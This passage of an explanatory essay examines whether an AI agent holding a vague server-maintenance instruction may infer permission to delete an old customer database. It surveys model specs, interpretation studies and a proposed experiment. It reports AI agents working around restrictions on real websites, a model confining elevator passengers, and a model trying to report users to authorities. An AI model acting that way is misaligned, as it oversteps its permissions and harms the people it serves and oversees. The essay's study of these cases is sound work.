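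The server agent could use the same tactics. It could look for a data retention policy or an old support ticket about the database, send its question, and compress log files while it waits. But in Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can't finish a task by guessing, because the task stays unfinished until the agent has the missing information. The model helps an agent choose between asking and searching, but the agent still needs the 98% threshold to keep it from acting on a guess.

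The hardest case is a disk that will fill at 3 a.m., when nobody is awake to answer, which leaves the agent to delete or decline. Urgency raises the value of a right deletion. If a crash would be so serious that a wrong deletion would do only twice as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold would drop to 67%, but an agent that is only 11% or 33% sure should still decline. It should first look for a smaller step. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure what the user wants. Moving the database to another company disk would also be a first use of the instruction, but the administrator could reverse it in the morning.

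When someone can answer, declining is seldom better than asking, even at 11%. The agent has to report the nearly full disk anyway, and adding a question takes almost no effort. If the answer would also settle what to do on two later nights, its expected value triples from 0.11 to 0.33, which outweighs the burden of asking. The company should then write the answer into the standing instruction, so that the next run does not have to infer its authority from what earlier runs did not do.

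## What developers' rules and tests of AI agents show

A company gives its AI agent standing instructions, but the developer of the underlying model has usually also trained it on general guidance about how to read instructions. That guidance affects what the agent does when an instruction such as "keep the server from running out of space" could be read to allow deleting an old customer database.

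### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, its guidance for its models, on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models should be able to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation, without departing from what people intend or escaping their oversight. An agent is often in that position when it first interprets its authority as covering an act, so OpenAI evidently does not want its models to refuse an act merely because it is new. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly described agents that fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

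Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old line by line. By his account, OpenAI wants a model to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to consider other evidence of what the person wants. If the model thinks the person might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check and, where necessary, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

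In one passage he quotes, OpenAI accepts that a purely literal model fails in cases that people "did not fully anticipate", but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may predict what a user would decide after more thought, but it should not treat the prediction as a decision the user has already made. Suppose the server agent reasons that the administrator would agree to deleting the old database if she thought about storage costs. Under OpenAI's guidance, that is a reason to raise the subject with her, but it does not give the agent authority to delete anything tonight.

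The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also deals with past practice, in a subsection called "consider context carefully". The subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the guidance extends to context from tools, which would presumably include a log that the agent opens. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should not overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request.

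On this description, history is a clue to what a person wants rather than a reason to demand clearer words. Justice Kagan used it as such a clue in the tariff case. But it matters whose history it is. A memory that the administrator rented more storage each time the disk filled is evidence of her preferences, while a log showing that the agent has never deleted a database is mainly evidence about the agent. The warning against overgeneralizing is sensible for both, but it doesn't help the agent decide how much weight to give three past rentals.

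Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its principle about controlling and communicating side effects to a lower level, where a user can explicitly override it. That change could add a second problem of interpretation, because if the administrator once told the agent not to worry about side effects, the agent has to decide whether she meant a slow website or lost customer records. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) discussed the request "clean up my desktop", which is much like the server instruction, and told models to ask when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent.

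Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for its Claude models. All its other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A model with the right character would presumably leave the customer database alone because, like a conscientious administrator, it would know what such records are for and would not need to check how many nights they had gone untouched. This helps when the agent has no log to consult, but a company can less easily predict where such a model will draw the line.

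In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a 37-page draft of its own rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and invited public comments. In an interview in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft wants the code to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

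This rule targets the right moment, when an agent is about to fail. But if biased reasoning has already led a model to conclude that the instruction covers databases, the model will not recognize its action as a workaround. The rule protects the database only if the model applies it before it reaches that conclusion. Novelty could be a useful trigger, whatever its value as evidence, because an agent can check fairly easily whether it has done something before but can hardly check whether its own reasoning is biased.

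Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI has measured the gap with tests that cover its whole Spec, including a model's personality and tone. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These models predate the October revision. First-time readings may also be such a small share of the test that a model could score 89% overall with almost any result on them.

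### Reading rules as lawyers read statutes

A model has to interpret its developer's general rules as well as its principal's instructions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator. It had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The researchers told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and that a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. When the researchers later told it that time had passed, it let the couple out because further confinement might do more harm than good.

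A duty to prevent harm could be read to include locking up passengers, but a building's owner would hardly expect that. Courts have ways to limit such readings, such as appeals, precedent and shared rules of interpretation. He and colleagues argue that the usual methods of training models on written principles have few similar mechanisms. Developers also leave no equivalent of a legislature's hearings and committee reports, which could help a reader find out what an unclear principle was for.

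To measure the problem, the researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, such as a rule that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85% of them.

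He and colleagues also tested whether models prefer broad or narrow readings of rules. They told each model to read a rule broadly, in light of its purpose, then narrowly, by its words, and then gave it no advice on how to read the rule. Where the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts on a conversation, they checked which verdict the model had reached without advice. On average, all five models leaned toward the broad reading, although most of them read a few rules narrowly.

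The rules in this study are mostly duties and limits, so the results don't show that an agent will also read its own authority broadly. Broad reading can make an agent more careful under a rule such as "demonstrate caution", but more dangerous under an instruction such as "keep the server from running out of space", where it gives the agent more freedom. The study tested only the first kind of text. The models were also judging finished responses, and had no task of their own that was about to fail.

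Disagreement usually fell when the researchers told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy. They tried 12 strategies adapted from legal practice on the five most disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, where 0 means full agreement and 1 means an even split between two verdicts. Judgments made without any strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy for every rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

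A company could use this finding to give its agent its own clear-statement rule, such as "Do not infer permission to delete data unless an instruction names the data." The rule would make different models, and different runs of one model, more likely to agree about the database. It would also have the drawback that critics of the major questions doctrine describe, because the company would have to name in advance every kind of data it might later want deleted.

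The other remedy He and colleagues tested was rewriting the rules. One model proposed small changes, and a second judged 5,000 conversations under the old and new wording, using each of the 12 strategies in turn. Entropy fell sharply for all five rules they tried, including these three.

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
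| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The first revision shows that a rewrite can produce agreement by requiring less. Judges could disagree about whether a soup recipe satisfies the original rule, because the recipe does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly satisfies the new one. Seven people compared the wordings, and most did not think the chosen revisions had substantially changed the meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still miss what its author wanted. An agent could make the server instruction clear by rewriting it as "delete whatever is largest" without learning anything about what the company wanted.

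Other researchers have tried giving models precedents, meaning earlier decisions about particular cases, to reuse. One example that He and colleagues cite is Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2024). The server agent's log may contain no such decision about databases, even for the three nights when the disk filled.

The company could fix that by having the agent record its reasons. An entry such as "disk full; left the old database because the customer is still active" is a conditional disclaimer. Once the customer has closed the account, the agent could see on a later run that the condition no longer holds. Without the reason, it would know only that the database had been left in place. The entry would still be weak evidence of what the company wants if the same model had written it without asking anyone.

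### Asking, acting and working around restrictions

Experiments on clarifying questions give a company some evidence of when its agent will ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked less often as they reasoned more, which is the most worrying finding for cases where an agent relies on a reading of its permissions for the first time. But in their household task, the agent did not know the user's preferences, and it had no record of a permission that it could have used on earlier days but had not. Wang and colleagues varied how agents shared a busy supervisor, which bears on the burden of asking but does not settle whether an unfamiliar act should prompt a question.

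In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

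These cases support the concern that an agent close to failure will find a way to continue. They are weaker evidence about first-time readings of a permission, because an agent that works around a restriction has already met a limit, while the server agent has a permission whose extent is uncertain. The incidents also don't show how often models stopped when they should have. Even if every action was the first of its kind, the harm or the restriction was reason enough to stop, so the cases don't show whether attention to novelty would have prevented any of them.

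He and colleagues mention an earlier example closer to a new reading of old words. Researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it thought they were doing something "egregiously immoral", though the company had not explicitly told it to. A principle that asks for responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could be read to support this. But He and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that a vague principle caused the behavior, and a model might equally have picked up the idea from stories about whistleblowers.

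### Changing only the history

None of these tests separates an act's newness from its harm. To do that, researchers would have to give an agent the same instruction, nearly full disk and database every time, and change only the log. The table lists five possible logs, all the same length so that the amount of reading does not affect the result. The probabilities are based on the same assumptions as before: the wording alone leaves a 50% chance that the agent has authority, and an agent with authority would use it on half of the nights when the disk filled.

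| What the log shows | Probability of authority |
|---|---|
| Unrelated events on another machine | 50% |
| 400 nights on which the disk never filled | 50% |
| 400 nights, with the disk full on three and the database left alone | 11% to 33% |
| The same, but the administrator read each report and rented storage | Lower still |
| Three full disks, with an old database deleted each time and the administrator content | Well above 50% |

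An agent should behave the same way after either of the first two logs. If it is more cautious after 400 nights on which the disk never filled, it is counting time instead of occasions for use. Comparing its behavior after the third and fourth logs would show whether it notices that the principal knew about the practice, as contract law would require.

The researchers should repeat the test with the cached images, where a mistake does little harm. With the database, a sensible agent would decline or ask after almost any of these histories, so the log might not visibly change its behavior. If nobody is awake to answer a question about the images, the agent should delete them at 50% and hold back at 11%, so a change in the history should change what it does.

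In separate runs, the researchers could also ask the agent to estimate the probability that it has authority. If the third log lowers both the estimate and the number of deletions, the agent is probably treating non-use as evidence that it lacks authority. If deletions fall but the estimate stays the same, the agent seems to be requiring clearer words for a new act, as Justice Gorsuch would. This comparison works only if the agent acts on the estimate it states. The researchers would have to check that, for example by rewording the instruction and seeing whether estimates and deletions rise and fall together.

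A test would need nearly 400 runs for each log to have a good chance of detecting a fall in deletions from 50% to 40%. That many runs are easy to do with software, but even thousands of runs of one scenario would show only how a model treats servers. A convincing study would use many settings, including ones in which the agent spends money or sends messages. It should also ask people who give instructions at work about the same histories, because a model could give the log exactly the weight the formula recommends and still do something the database's administrator didn't expect.
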